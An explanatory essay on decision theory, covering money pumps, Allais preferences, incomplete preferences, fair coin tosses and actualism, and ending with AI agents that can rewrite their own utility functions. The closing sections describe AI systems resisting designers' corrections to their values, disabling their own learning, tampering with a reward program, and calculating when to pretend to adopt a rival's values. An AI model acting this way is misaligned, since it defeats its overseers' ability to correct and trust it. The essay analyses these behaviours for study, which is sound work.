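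Lara Buchak defends the Allais preferences without treating certainty as valuable in itself. According to Thoma, she holds that gambles matter only because of the outcomes they may lead to, but that reasonable people can differ in how cautiously they pursue good outcomes. Frieda's extra weight on the worst outcome is a simple example of such caution, and Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows more general weightings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the rivals to expected utility theory by whether they reject its utility function, its probability function or its rule for combining the two. Buchak's theory rejects only the rule.

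Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* responds to two critics, Richard Pettigrew and R. A. Briggs, who both argue that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Pettigrew also thinks that expected utility theory can capture risk-weighted preferences. Briggs objects that risk-weighted agents lose a useful way to simplify decisions. For instance, an expected-utility maximiser facing Allais's tickets can ignore the first 89, while Frieda, a risk-weighted agent, has to take them into account. Buchak maintains that neither argument succeeds.

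Thoma's own objection to the dynamic argument begins with the question of which of Frieda's attitudes define her ends. Suppose her attitudes to gambles do, so that she wants a safe gamble for its own sake. When she gets to choose, her options are the certain $1 million and the 10/11 chance of $5 million. She prefers the certain million, and taking it best serves the ends she has then. She wanted a different plan before the draw, but that preference was about gambles she no longer faces, so she can't be criticised for failing to serve it.

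But Frieda may still care about the whole gamble, including the risk she has already survived, as the economist Mark Machina thinks people can. If so, she should gamble as planned, and a sophisticated chooser, who goes by the options still open to her, would be making the mistake. Hammond's two requirements each make sense on one view of what Frieda wants, but Thoma argues that no single view supports both.

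Treating attitudes to gambles as ends would also make almost any choice defensible. Someone might want certainty so badly that she preferred a sure dollar to a coin toss paying two dollars on heads and three on tails. Her choice would be defensible because it gave her the certainty she wanted, even though she would get less money however the coin landed.

Now suppose that only outcomes matter to Frieda. Thoma compares her to the Cookie Monster, who wants nothing but cookies. He has 40 and can exchange them for an even chance of 100 or none. His desire for cookies doesn't settle whether he should, so either choice seems reasonable. If Frieda's desire for money likewise doesn't settle which risks she should take, she still has reason to regret the fee, because paying it left her poorer on every ticket. But she could have avoided that loss without becoming an expected-utility maximiser. She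 could have refused to pay and then either gambled, although by then she would have preferred the million, or taken the million. Neither choice is unreasonable for someone who wants money, so neither gives her a reason to change her attitude to risk.

Gustafsson rejects this way out. He thinks it would be irrational for Frieda to gamble if she prefers the million, all things considered, when she gets to choose. Her plan was a way to get a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million, and those are no longer her options. She might change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she will want to gamble. But he argues that if she has to change her preferences to avoid losing money, there was something wrong with them. She might care about keeping to her plan for its own sake, but he sees no reason to care about an old plan once the grounds for making it no longer apply.

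They disagree about what Frieda's preference for the million represents. If it takes account of everything she cares about, as Gustafsson assumes, she can hardly have a reason to act against it. But if she cares only about money, and her preference is one acceptable way of pursuing it, she can act against that preference without giving up anything she values. Hammond's potential addict would have to accept an outcome he had come to like less in order to stop, whereas Frieda would only have to take a reasonable risk. For an agent like her, Thoma's objection seems right, and maximising expected utility is one of several ways to avoid the loss.

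Someone writing down Frieda's values should therefore ask whether certainty matters to her for its own sake. If it does, it belongs in the description of the outcomes, and a utility function may fit her after all. If it doesn't, she could become an expected-utility maximiser in two ways. She could keep her utilities and stop giving extra weight to the worst outcome, in which case she would take the gamble in the first choice, since 1.015 is more than 1. Or she could lower the utility of $5 million to 1.05. She would then still take the certain million in the first choice but switch to the 11% chance in the second, since 0.11 is more than 0.105.

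Either repair leaves her ranking of the three outcomes unchanged. If her utilities only summarise her preferences, neither repair is more faithful. But if five million dollars really is worth 1.25 times as much to her as one million, the second repair preserves her caution by misrepresenting how much she cares about money.

### Preferences with gaps

People sometimes have no preference between two options without being indifferent. Gustafsson mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's example of someone who must choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. An extra $100 for enlisting wouldn't settle the matter, and neither would an extra $100 for staying at home, though either would if he were indifferent. A utility function would have to assign the two options either equal utilities, in which case any improvement to one would make him prefer it, or unequal utilities, in which case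 he would already have a preference. His preferences therefore violate completeness, and no utility function can represent them.

A gap like this may seem to expose him to a loss. Suppose he can stay at home for free. Someone offers him a place in the army, and he accepts, since he doesn't prefer staying. Then someone offers to let him go home for $100, and he accepts that too, since he doesn't prefer the army to being at home with $100 less. He ends up back at home with $100 less than he started with.

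He doesn't have to make both swaps, and he might well stay in the army. Gustafsson nevertheless argues that the first swap, enlisting, is irrational. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be. Paying to return home isn't, because he can no longer stay there for free and doesn't prefer the army to what he gets. So enlisting must be irrational, and since the rationality of a choice shouldn't depend on what he does later, it is irrational even if he never pays to go home. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent takes precautions against such sequences, and he relies on this in his argument for completeness.

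The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a simpler defence: never choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. A man who follows this policy won't pay $100 to go back home, because he has already turned down staying there for free. Gustafsson objects to such policies that the free option has gone, so it shouldn't affect what the man does now. This was a serious objection to Frieda's gambling, because she preferred the million, but it is much weaker here, because staying in the army doesn't go against any of the man's preferences. Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require the man to follow Thornley's policy. But the man can follow it without being irrational, so he can keep the gap in his preferences without losing $100.

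Bales reports that Thornley denies that any exploitation argument for completeness applies to advanced AI systems. Bales suspects that one does, at least for modelling those systems' behaviour, but doesn't argue the point in detail.

A further worry is that the policy gradually fills in the gaps in the man's preferences. Once he has turned down staying for free, he behaves as if he preferred the army to going home for $100. But if he had started in the army, without having turned down an earlier offer, he could have paid the $100 without breaking the policy. Because his behaviour depends on what he has refused, it can't be predicted from a fixed ranking of the two options. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a choice rule that keeps agents with such gaps from carrying out a plan worse than another they could have followed. It also examines how far such an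 agent might come to act as if its preferences were complete.

Some researchers want to build agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences. *On Money-Pump Arguments* mentions designs that give up completeness to address the shutdown problem, the difficulty of making a capable AI system that won't resist people turning it off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last the same length of time. Such an agent would have no preference between running for a day and running for a year, and a small reward wouldn't create one. He shows that, under some further conditions, it would maximise expected utility while ignoring how probable each length of time was. It could still pursue its other goals.

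### Risks that no prize outweighs

Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. His example of someone who violates continuity is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second candy bar. No utility function fits her preferences, because if death had any finite utility, a small enough chance of it would be worth taking.

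Suppose she already has the second candy bar along with some tiny risk of death. She would pay a fixed amount, perhaps a penny, to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The smaller the risk, the more likely it is that she has paid for nothing, but this is never certain, since there is always some chance that the penny saves her life. Gustafsson still considers this a sign of irrationality, and suggests that if death were infinitely worse, she ought to pay any finite sum for the same tiny improvement, which seems fanatical. He allows that an infinite difference in value might be just what justifies it.

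Bales is less willing to count such payments against an agent. An AI system that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would accept a fixed cost to avoid any chance of it, but Bales doesn't think others could easily take advantage of this. In a Pascal's mugging, the system would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether it could do more with the money elsewhere.

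An agent who violates only continuity can still write her values down, using two numbers for each outcome instead of one. Suppose Ruth will not accept any increase in the chance of a patient's death for her own convenience. She can compare her options by the expected number of deaths and use her other values only to break ties. This method ranks every gamble and satisfies transitivity and independence. Replacing her two numbers with a single utility would commit her to some exchange rate between her patients' lives and her convenience. If she sincerely rejects every such rate, using a single number changes her values, and no money pump gives her a reason to accept that change.

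## Moral choices that reverse over time

A mother has two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The example comes from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Like Frieda's preferences in the Allais case, the mother's preference for tossing violates independence, but her reason is fairness rather than caution.

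Suppose she cares only about who gets the treat. Let *a* be the utility of Abby getting it and *b* the utility of Ben getting it. The toss has an expected utility of *a*/2 + *b*/2, which is halfway between the two. If *a* and *b* are equal, the toss is exactly as good as giving the treat to either child, and if they differ, it is worse than giving it to her favourite. A biased coin doesn't help, because a weighted average of two numbers can't be higher than the larger one. No utility function that depends only on who gets the treat can therefore make tossing the single best option.

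Now suppose she tosses the coin and Abby wins. Ben points out that his mother said she would rather toss a coin than give Abby the treat for certain, and she is now about to give it to Abby for certain. He says that by her own preferences, she should toss again.

If she accepted this argument every time, she would never hand over the treat. If she accepted it only once, and only when Ben lost, his chance of getting the treat would have been 3/4. Machina's mother tells Ben he has had his chance. Her answer makes sense, but it appeals to a past risk, so an agent who considers only what can still happen cannot give that answer.

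### A bonus for fairness

The mother can include the past in her description of the outcomes. Let the treat be worth *v* to her whichever child gets it, plus a bonus *f* if that child received it after a fair toss.

| | Before the toss | After Abby has won |
|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abby | *v* | *v* + *f* |
| Give the treat to Ben | *v* | *v* |
| Toss, or toss again | *v* + *f* | *v* |

If *f* is positive, she tosses once and gives Abby the treat. A second toss would earn no bonus because the procedure as a whole would favour Ben, since she wouldn't have tossed again if he had won. If any toss earned the bonus, however many had gone before, tossing again would be as good as handing over the treat. If every toss added another *f*, she would keep tossing for ever.

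Any positive bonus is enough for a mother without a favourite. But suppose she would rather Abby had the treat, so that giving it to Abby is worth 10 and giving it to Ben is worth 8, and the bonus *f* is 1.5. An honest toss has an expected utility of ½ × 11.5 + ½ × 9.5 = 10.5, which is better than the 10 she gets by giving the treat straight to Abby. If Ben wins, however, giving him the treat is worth 9.5 and giving it to Abby anyway is worth 10. She no longer wants to carry out her plan, although her utility function is the same and the plan already covered the possibility that Ben would win.

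The result that an expected-utility maximiser keeps her plans assumes that what she would do at a later point doesn't affect what happens if she never reaches that point. Here it does, because if the mother would give Abby the treat even when Ben won, the toss was a sham and Abby's win wasn't fair either. The mother is like the driver in the desert, who got her ride only if she was going to pay for it. The mother can avoid this problem by asking a neighbour to toss the coin and hand over the treat. If fairness matters enough to her that the bonus is above 2, she doesn't need the neighbour, because she would rather give Ben the treat he has won.

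### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The mother's problem goes back to the economist Peter Diamond's objection to John Harsanyi. In 1955 Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that an impartial planner's preferences do too, and that the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is. He argued that the planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Diamond's reply, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), describes a planner who has one good to give to either of two equally deserving people. If having the good is worth 1 to each of them and going without is worth 0, the sum is 1 whether the planner picks one person, picks the other or tosses a coin. Harsanyi's planner is therefore indifferent, but many people think the toss is better because it gives both candidates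 a chance.

Harsanyi can use the bonus *f* as a partial defence. If Abby and Ben are each better off for having had a fair chance, that benefit belongs in their own utilities, and the planner can still add those utilities up. The defence fails if fairness matters beyond its benefit to them.

One could instead keep the outcomes simple and change how the planner adds utilities. Suppose she adds the square roots of the two people's expected utilities, which favours equality. Picking one person gives √1 + √0 = 1, and tossing a coin gives √½ + √½, or about 1.41, so she tosses. But once the coin has landed, the winner's expected utility is 1 and the loser's is 0. If she applies the formula again, another toss would raise the total from 1 back to 1.41, as Ben claimed. She could instead add the square roots of what the two people finally receive, and then average that total over the coin's outcomes.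 But the total is 1 whoever wins, so she has no reason to toss. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) explain in *When Fair Isn’t Fair* that the problem is general, because a planner who looks only at people's chances of getting the good, and strictly prefers to divide those chances, will want to divide them again when she learns more.

### Can one value fair chances and stay consistent?

Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that people like the mother needn't be inconsistent. They suggest that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, and that each further bit of chance is worth less than the one before. A half-chance of the treat is then worth more than half as much as the treat. The square roots are an example of this if we apply them to each child's chances over the whole procedure. Tossing once is worth about 1.41. Tossing again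 whenever Abby wins gives her a 1/4 chance and Ben a 3/4 chance, which is worth √¼ + √¾, or only about 1.37. The mother therefore has a reason to stop after one toss.

Their main example makes the planner's temptation stronger. She can give a good to Rob, or she can toss a coin to decide between Beth and Gus, but the toss slightly reduces the winner's benefit. For example, Rob would get 1 unit of benefit, while Beth or Gus would get 0.9. Although the toss leaves Rob out, it spreads the chances more evenly than giving him the good for certain, so she prefers it if the reduction is small enough. Once Beth wins, nothing is left to chance, and the planner can give Beth 0.9 or Rob 1. If only the size of the benefit now matters, she gives the good to Rob.

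A planner who foresees this might conclude that she can't use a coin to be fair, and so give the good to Rob at the start. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people often toss coins and abide by the result. On their account, the toss benefited both Beth and Gus by giving them a chance, and Gus keeps that benefit even though he lost. Giving the good to Rob afterwards would destroy the benefit the planner had given them. She can see this in advance, so she expects to stick to her plan and does.

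The argument assumes that the chances are objective probabilities, not just the planner's confidence. It also assumes that caring about chances for their own sake is rationally permissible, though Bradley and Stefánsson don't say it is required. Finally, it assumes that breaking the plan takes away a benefit people have already received.

This last assumption is the hardest to accept. If the planner was very likely to honour the result when she tossed the coin, then Gus really did have about a half-chance, and it is hard to see how anything she does afterwards could change that. If she was always going to give the good to Rob, Gus never had a chance that she could later take away. His chance depended on her being the kind of person who keeps to the result. This supports becoming such a person, but it doesn't fully explain why the planner shouldn't make an exception once the coin has landed.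 A simpler explanation in Beth's case is that she has a right to the good because she won the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this explanation as compatible with theirs.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend every violation of an axiom this way. An agent with the Allais preferences who wants to avoid risk can still avoid it after part of the draw, by taking the certain million. They therefore advise her to plan on the million from the start if she knows she will choose at that stage. They think she may still prefer the gamble when she has to settle everything before the draw. They give up the requirement that she rank a plan exactly as she would a single gamble with the same prizes and probabilities. The mother's case is different because what she cares about has already happened by the time she hands over the treat.

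A person who wants a fair toss may also have a reason to avoid information, which would usually be a strange way to make a decision. If the mother sees how the coin has landed before she has said which side is Abby's, she can no longer use that toss to give both children a chance.

### Choosing before and after a lottery

Ben's complaint suggests that people may judge fairness by the procedure before a draw and by the result after it. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, expected this pattern to be common, because people see the whole procedure at the start but afterwards mostly notice who got what. They noted that nobody had yet looked for it directly. They also thought organisations could help people keep to a fair procedure. For example, a contract can hold a worker to a system that assigns attractive and unattractive tasks by chance, even in months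 when he gets the worse ones.

Andreoni and colleagues tested for such reversals with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. In each round, 20 lottery tickets went to two poor Kenyan families, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, and the participant divided the other ten. The researchers chose families of similar composition and didn't tell participants which was which, so participants had no reason to favour either.

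Suppose the computer has given eight tickets to family A and two to family B. A participant who wants equal chances gives two of her ten tickets to A and eight to B, so that each family has ten. She then learns that the winning ticket is one of hers, but not which one. The computer's tickets can no longer win, and B holds eight of the ten that still can. The researchers unexpectedly let her divide her tickets again.

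One group of 71 participants had previously made choices only before the draw. They changed 68.3% of the allocations they could revise, and 71.1% of those changes were to an even split of five tickets each. Across all four main groups, participants first made the chances equal overall and then split their own tickets evenly in 44.3% of the pairs of choices. In another 17.2%, they made the chances equal overall and left them that way, as Machina's mother did. The reversals were about as common among people who had earlier made choices both before and after draws, so they didn't depend on having made choices at only one of those stages.

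Most participants weren't choosing at random between options they considered equally good. In a separate group, the researchers offered to increase the prize if participants gave all their tickets to the family they had given fewer. Participants refused 75% of the time when offered an extra 10 cents, and 47% of the time when offered an extra $5. Those who refused the extra $5 in effect valued the more equal chances at more than half of the original prize.

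### Inconsistency or a steady rule?

The person who revises her tickets ends up giving the families unequal chances. Family A wins if one of the computer's eight tickets comes up, which has a probability of 8/20 = 0.4. It also wins half the time when the winning ticket is one of hers, which adds ½ × ½ = 0.25. A's total chance is therefore 65%, although she seemed to want 50%.

Andreoni and colleagues compare several explanations. She may care about the families' chances at each moment, and so change her mind like the planner who kept applying the square-root formula. Or she may follow a rule that never changes, such as "whenever I have to divide something between people whose claims differ only by luck, I make them equal". Applied before the draw, the rule tells her to balance all 20 tickets, and applied afterwards, it tells her to balance the ten that still count. A resolute participant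 wouldn't revise at all. These explanations make different predictions:

| | Revises after the draw | Wants to give up the chance to revise | Instructions in advance, in case one of her tickets wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about chances at each moment | yes | yes, if she foresees the change | keep the first allocation |
| Follows the rule | yes | no | split evenly |
| Resolute | no | indifferent | keep the first allocation |

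To test the demand for commitment, the researchers let 72 participants experience revising their choices and then offered them the option of ruling out revision in later rounds. Participants ruled it out 40.6% of the time, kept it 30.2% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't mind. These figures don't show that many regretted their reversals, because the demand for commitment came mostly from people who had no use for it. Those who had never revised ruled out revision more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same choice twice. Those who had switched from equal chances to an even split at both opportunities ruled it out only 17% of the time and kept it more than half the time.

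For the planning test, 46 other participants divided their tickets and then said, before learning anything about the draw, what they wanted to happen if one of their tickets won. They asked for an even split in 57% of cases and equal chances overall in only 16%, close to the 53% and 15% for people who made their final choice after the news. Most of them therefore wanted in advance what they would later have chosen, which is hard to explain if the news changed their preferences.

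Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people who reverse their choices follow a steady rule, although a minority do seem inconsistent. The participants' own explanations fit this. Nearly everyone who switched from equal chances to an even split said they had tried to give the families equal chances both times, and nobody mentioned a conflict.

A steady rule isn't quite the same as a considered value, though. A participant's first allocation matters only if one of her tickets wins, and then her advance instructions replace it. Someone who gives eight tickets to B, and then asks for an even split if one of her tickets wins, has made her first choice carefully even though it affects nobody. She may have overlooked this, or she may think each division should be fair in itself. Andreoni and colleagues don't claim to know which, though they found similar behaviour in a simpler task where people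 divided money instead of tickets.

Anyone writing down her values could find out what she wants by telling her that A will have a 65% chance. If this bothers her, she wants equal chances overall, and the rule was a poor way of getting them. If it doesn't, her utility function has to take account of how she acted at each stage, and her choices were consistent all along.

The same question arises in politics. People may think it fair for insurers to charge the sick more if everyone could have bought cover while healthy. They may then want to help those who didn't buy it and fell ill. Andreoni and colleagues point out that this help weakens the incentive to buy insurance. A voter who supports both policies may have changed her mind, or she may have applied the same rule about equality both times without considering the combined effect.

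### Giving now and pledging to give later

People also seem to be more generous with money they don't have to hand over yet. In *Give More Tomorrow* (2011), the economist Anna Breman reports that regular donors to Swedish charities agreed to larger increases in their monthly gifts when asked to start after a delay than when asked to start immediately. In *Time Inconsistent Charitable Giving* (2016), James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia likewise report that people in a laboratory gave more when they decided in advance than when they had to pay at once.

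Present bias alone doesn't explain these reversals. Suppose a donor multiplies the value of anything that happens after today by 0.6. When she pays for a gift, she loses 10 units of satisfaction and gains 8 at the same moment. She refuses to give today because 8 is less than 10, and she refuses to pledge for next month because 4.8 is less than 6. Delay shrinks both numbers by the same proportion, so it can change her decision only if some of the satisfaction she gets from the gift isn't postponed along with the payment.

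That could happen in more than one way. She might get immediate pleasure from saying yes. She might care about work the charity will do in two months, regardless of when she pays for it. Or she might not discount at all but be short of money until payday, so that the same gift would be less of a hardship next month.

| | Give today | Pledge today for next month | When the payment is due |
|---|---|---|---|
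| Enjoys agreeing (7) | 7 against 10: refuses | 7 against 6: agrees | 0 against 10: wants to cancel |
| Cares about later work (12) | 7.2 against 10: refuses | 7.2 against 6: agrees | 7.2 against 10: wants to cancel |
| Short of money (gift worth 8) | 8 against 10: refuses | 8 against 6: agrees | 8 against 6: pays |

Only the donor who is short of money has a fixed ranking of complete outcomes. We could tell the other two apart by offering them a pledge they can't cancel. The donor who cares about the charity's work would welcome it, because today she wants the payment to go through. The donor who enjoys agreeing would rather keep the option to cancel, since she has already had the pleasure of agreeing.

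Many charitable pledges aren't binding, so a charity may receive much less than people promise. In *The Pledging Puzzle* (2021), Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that such pledges can still be useful, because they show a charity which people are inclined to give. In their experiment, thanking the people who had chosen to pledge made them less likely to back out. A large pledge is therefore weak evidence of how much someone values a cause, since it may only reflect how much they dislike saying no.

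### Professor Procrastinate

A donor who knows she will cancel her pledge has to decide whether to make it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss a similar choice in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), in which Professor Procrastinate has to decide whether to accept an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although he could. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate review.

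Jackson and Pargetter say that he should decline. They defend actualism, the view that what he ought to do depends on what would actually happen if he did it, including what he would do later. Possibilists disagree and say that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him over time. He can write the review, so they think the fact that he won't doesn't justify declining.

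Critics of actualism object that it lets people escape their duties by having bad characters. On this view, a conscientious professor ought to accept, while a lazy one may decline. Malice makes the problem worse, since a malicious man could justify a small cruelty on the grounds that he would otherwise commit a larger one. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that Procrastinate is still open to criticism, because he also ought to accept *and* write, and he fails to do so. But this has the odd result that he ought to accept and write, yet ought not to accept.

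Possibilism avoids that oddity but can give disastrous advice. If Procrastinate follows it by accepting, and then behaves as everyone knows he will, the book gets no review. The consequences are more serious if a surgeon takes on an operation because the best plan is for him to do it sober, when he knows that he will be drunk. Possibilists can reply that the surgeon ought to take on the operation and stay sober, but that given that he won't stay sober, he ought to let a colleague operate. This is sensible, but he then needs the second piece of advice to decide what to do now.

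Some philosophers, including Douglas Portmore, look for a middle position by asking what the agent can bring about through a decision he makes now. If a firm decision today would get the review written, Procrastinate should make that decision and accept. If no decision he could make today would last until the summer, he should decline. This answers much of the worry about excuses, because he can't cite a future failure that he could prevent by deciding now. A man who could stop himself from committing the larger cruelty has to do that instead of committing the smaller one. The worry remains where an agent's resolve is too weak, because his weakness then still changes what he ought to do.

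Expected utility theory fits this middle position best, because it applies to what an agent can choose now and assigns probabilities to what he will do later. Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by someone else 6, and no review 0. If the probability that he will write it is *p*, accepting is worth 10*p*, so he should accept only if *p* is above 0.6. He can decline without caring any less about the book. He may also be able to raise *p*. If it is 0.1 now, but would rise to 0.7 if he promised the editor a draft by Friday and told his colleagues, then accepting on those terms is worth 7. Even if the embarrassment and the hurry reduce this to 6.5, accepting is still better than leaving the review to someone else, which is worth 6.

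## When an agent can change its own utility function

Professor Procrastinate could make himself more likely to write the review by promising the editor a draft. A pill that made him love reviewing books would also work, but by changing what he wants. People have, at best, crude ways of changing their own wants. A computer program that can edit its own code might replace its utility function as easily as any other part. One claim in Kruel's posts was that a maximiser would do this.

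### Why an agent would keep its goals

The best-known argument that an agent wouldn't change its own utility function comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. One of these is goal preservation, the tendency to keep one's present terminal values from changing. An agent considering a new goal hasn't adopted it yet, so it evaluates the change by its current goal, and by that standard keeping the current goal is usually better.

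Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a system that loves books. If an arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them, its future self would destroy the books it now wants to protect, so it has reason to guard against such a change. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that a robot built to win chess games would resist even a milder change, such as being made to value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

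This argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its current goal and can foresee how a new goal would change its behaviour, but an agent might do neither.

### Three agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that acts in steps. At step *t*, the agent acts in the world and chooses its next utility function, *u*ₜ₊₁, which may be the same as its current one. It then observes something, and the next step begins. A utility function gives every history so far a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over all future steps, after multiplying each one by a factor γ, which is less than 1, for every step of delay.

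They define three agents, which differ in how they work out this sum. If *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*, and the sums run over every *k* from *t* onwards, the agents maximise these quantities:

| Agent | What it maximises at step *t* |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Eₛ[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)] |
| Ignorant | Eₛ[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)] |
| Realistic | Eₐ[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)] |

Eₛ is the expected value if the agent keeps its present policy (its rule for choosing actions) however it changes itself. Eₐ is the expected value given the policies the agent will actually have. Only Eₐ accounts for the fact that an agent that adopts a new utility function will then follow a policy suited to that function.

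The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its present function but doesn't account for how a change of function would change its behaviour. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts how it would behave after a change.

Everitt and colleagues prove a result about each agent. It is always optimal for the hedonistic agent to switch to a utility function that gives 1 to every history. No step can be worth more than 1, so the total can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The constant function reaches this limit whatever happens in the world. The result still holds if we replace Eₛ with Eₐ, so it doesn't depend on the agent predicting its own behaviour poorly.

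The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself. It gives the same score to two plans that differ only in the policy they install for the next step, because it expects to go on acting as it does now in either case. It may still change itself by accident. A Mars rover of this kind, deciding whether to drive into a rock, would not consider that the crash might damage the computer that makes its decisions.

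The realistic agent makes only harmless changes if its first policy is the best one by its first utility function, *u*₁. Every policy it later installs will then choose actions that are just as good by *u*₁ as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof resembles the earlier proof that an agent with a fixed utility function keeps her plans. Suppose the agent were about to install a policy that would act worse, by *u*₁, after some observation it might make. Keeping the old policy would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other, so installing the new one can't be its best action. Like the earlier proof, this one doesn't cover situations that the agent's own choices rule out.

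Hibbard had proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle what happens in a tie, when changing and not changing look equally good to the agent. Under Hibbard's rule, an ignorant agent would also keep its utility function, but only because it saw no difference between keeping it and losing it. Everitt and colleagues' own result holds however the realistic agent breaks ties. The agent may rewrite its code to run faster, for instance, as long as it still chooses equally well.

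### A hundred paperclips or a report of a thousand

Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If it keeps this function, it will make 100. It could instead switch to a function that equals 1,000 whatever happens, but it would then stop making paperclips.

| | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | switch |
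| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | either |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | keep |

The ignorant machine assigns 100 to switching because it thinks it would keep making paperclips afterwards. The realistic machine knows it would stop, and it doesn't count a high report as a paperclip.

All three machines maximise an expected sum of utilities, so the instruction "maximise expected utility" fits each of them. The subscript on the utility function determines whether maximising that sum also serves the machine's current values. With *u*ₖ₊₁ in the sum, the machine can choose any function that makes the total large, and paperclips count only while they raise it. With *u*ₜ, the total measures the paperclips themselves. Ruth would likewise judge the clinic's offer of golf by her present function and turn it down. As in her case, comparing two functions requires a common scale, which Everitt and colleagues supply by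 making every function run from 0 to 1. In their model the hundred paperclips might be worth 0.1 and the constant report 1.

### Keeping the wrong function

A realistic agent can still fail to do what the people who wrote its utility function wanted. Everitt and colleagues describe a machine that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and whose utility is the reward the chess program sends back. A bug lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1 for ever. A realistic agent wouldn't use the bug, because its future self would then have no reason to play well. But their theorem doesn't rule out the agent keeping its utility function and feeding it false evidence, by tampering with the chess program so that rewards arrive whether it wins or not.

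Whether an agent has a reason to change its utility function depends on what the function measures. Omohundro compares two chess robots, one whose goal is to increase the number in an internal register and one whose goal is to win games. Only the first would gain by changing the register directly. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) say that when a machine we thought was trying to win does this, we were mistaken about its goal. On their account, its goal was always a high number, and winning was the best way to get one until it found another way.

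A realistic agent also protects any mistakes in its utility function. If its designers left something out and later try to add it, the change scores badly by the agent's current function, so Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist. They expect the same problem with an agent that learns what to value through changes to *u*₁, because it would want to stop learning.

Suppose a household robot should serve the drink its owner prefers, which is equally likely to be tea or coffee. Its designers first make it value cups of tea, and plan to switch it to valuing coffee if the owner turns out to prefer coffee. Under its first utility function, allowing the switch leaves only a half-chance of making tea, so the robot does better to disable its own learning. Now suppose its function instead assigns 1 to serving the preferred drink and 0 to serving the other. Serving tea without asking is worth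 0.5 and asking first is worth 1, so the robot asks. Its function never changes, and learning affects only its probabilities. Designers who expect to be wrong about an agent's values can therefore do better by writing their uncertainty into the function than by planning to replace the function later.

### Changing under a threat

In his talk, Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. First, an agent's utility function may refer to itself, for example if the agent wants its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible. Second, storing the function may take so much space that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Third, an agent in a conflict may be safer if it comes to value revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and lets its enemies see that it does. Omohundro found the third exception the most interesting and credits it to Carl Shulman.

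Threats work in a similar way. Suppose a rival will wreck most of the paperclip machine's factory unless the machine adopts a compromise function, which counts each paperclip and each staple as half a unit. The machine will make 40 paperclips if it keeps its own function, or 70 paperclips and 60 staples if it adopts the compromise. The realistic machine uses its present function to compare 70 paperclips with 40, so it switches.

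This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself. The rival violates that assumption by looking inside the machine and responding to what it finds. The machine still decides using its present utility function and its predicted behaviour, but in this case they favour changing the function.

Miller and colleagues ask why the machine would change its function when it could keep the old one and act as the compromise would require, making the same 70 paperclips or perhaps more. They answer with the example of a villain who has a brain scanner and will shoot anyone whose utility function he dislikes, however they behave. They conclude that an AI will usually change its function only if it expects the change to produce a better outcome by the standard of its old function, it cares how others treat it,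 and others can observe its function at least in part.

If the rival can't reliably tell whether the machine has changed its utility function, pretending to change may be better than changing. Suppose the machine would make 90 paperclips if the pretence succeeded, but only 40 if the rival discovered it and wrecked the factory. If the chance of discovery is *q*, pretending yields an expected 90(1 − *q*) + 40*q* paperclips, which is more than the 70 from changing as long as *q* is below 0.4. The machine therefore has reason to change only if the rival is likely enough to detect a pretence.

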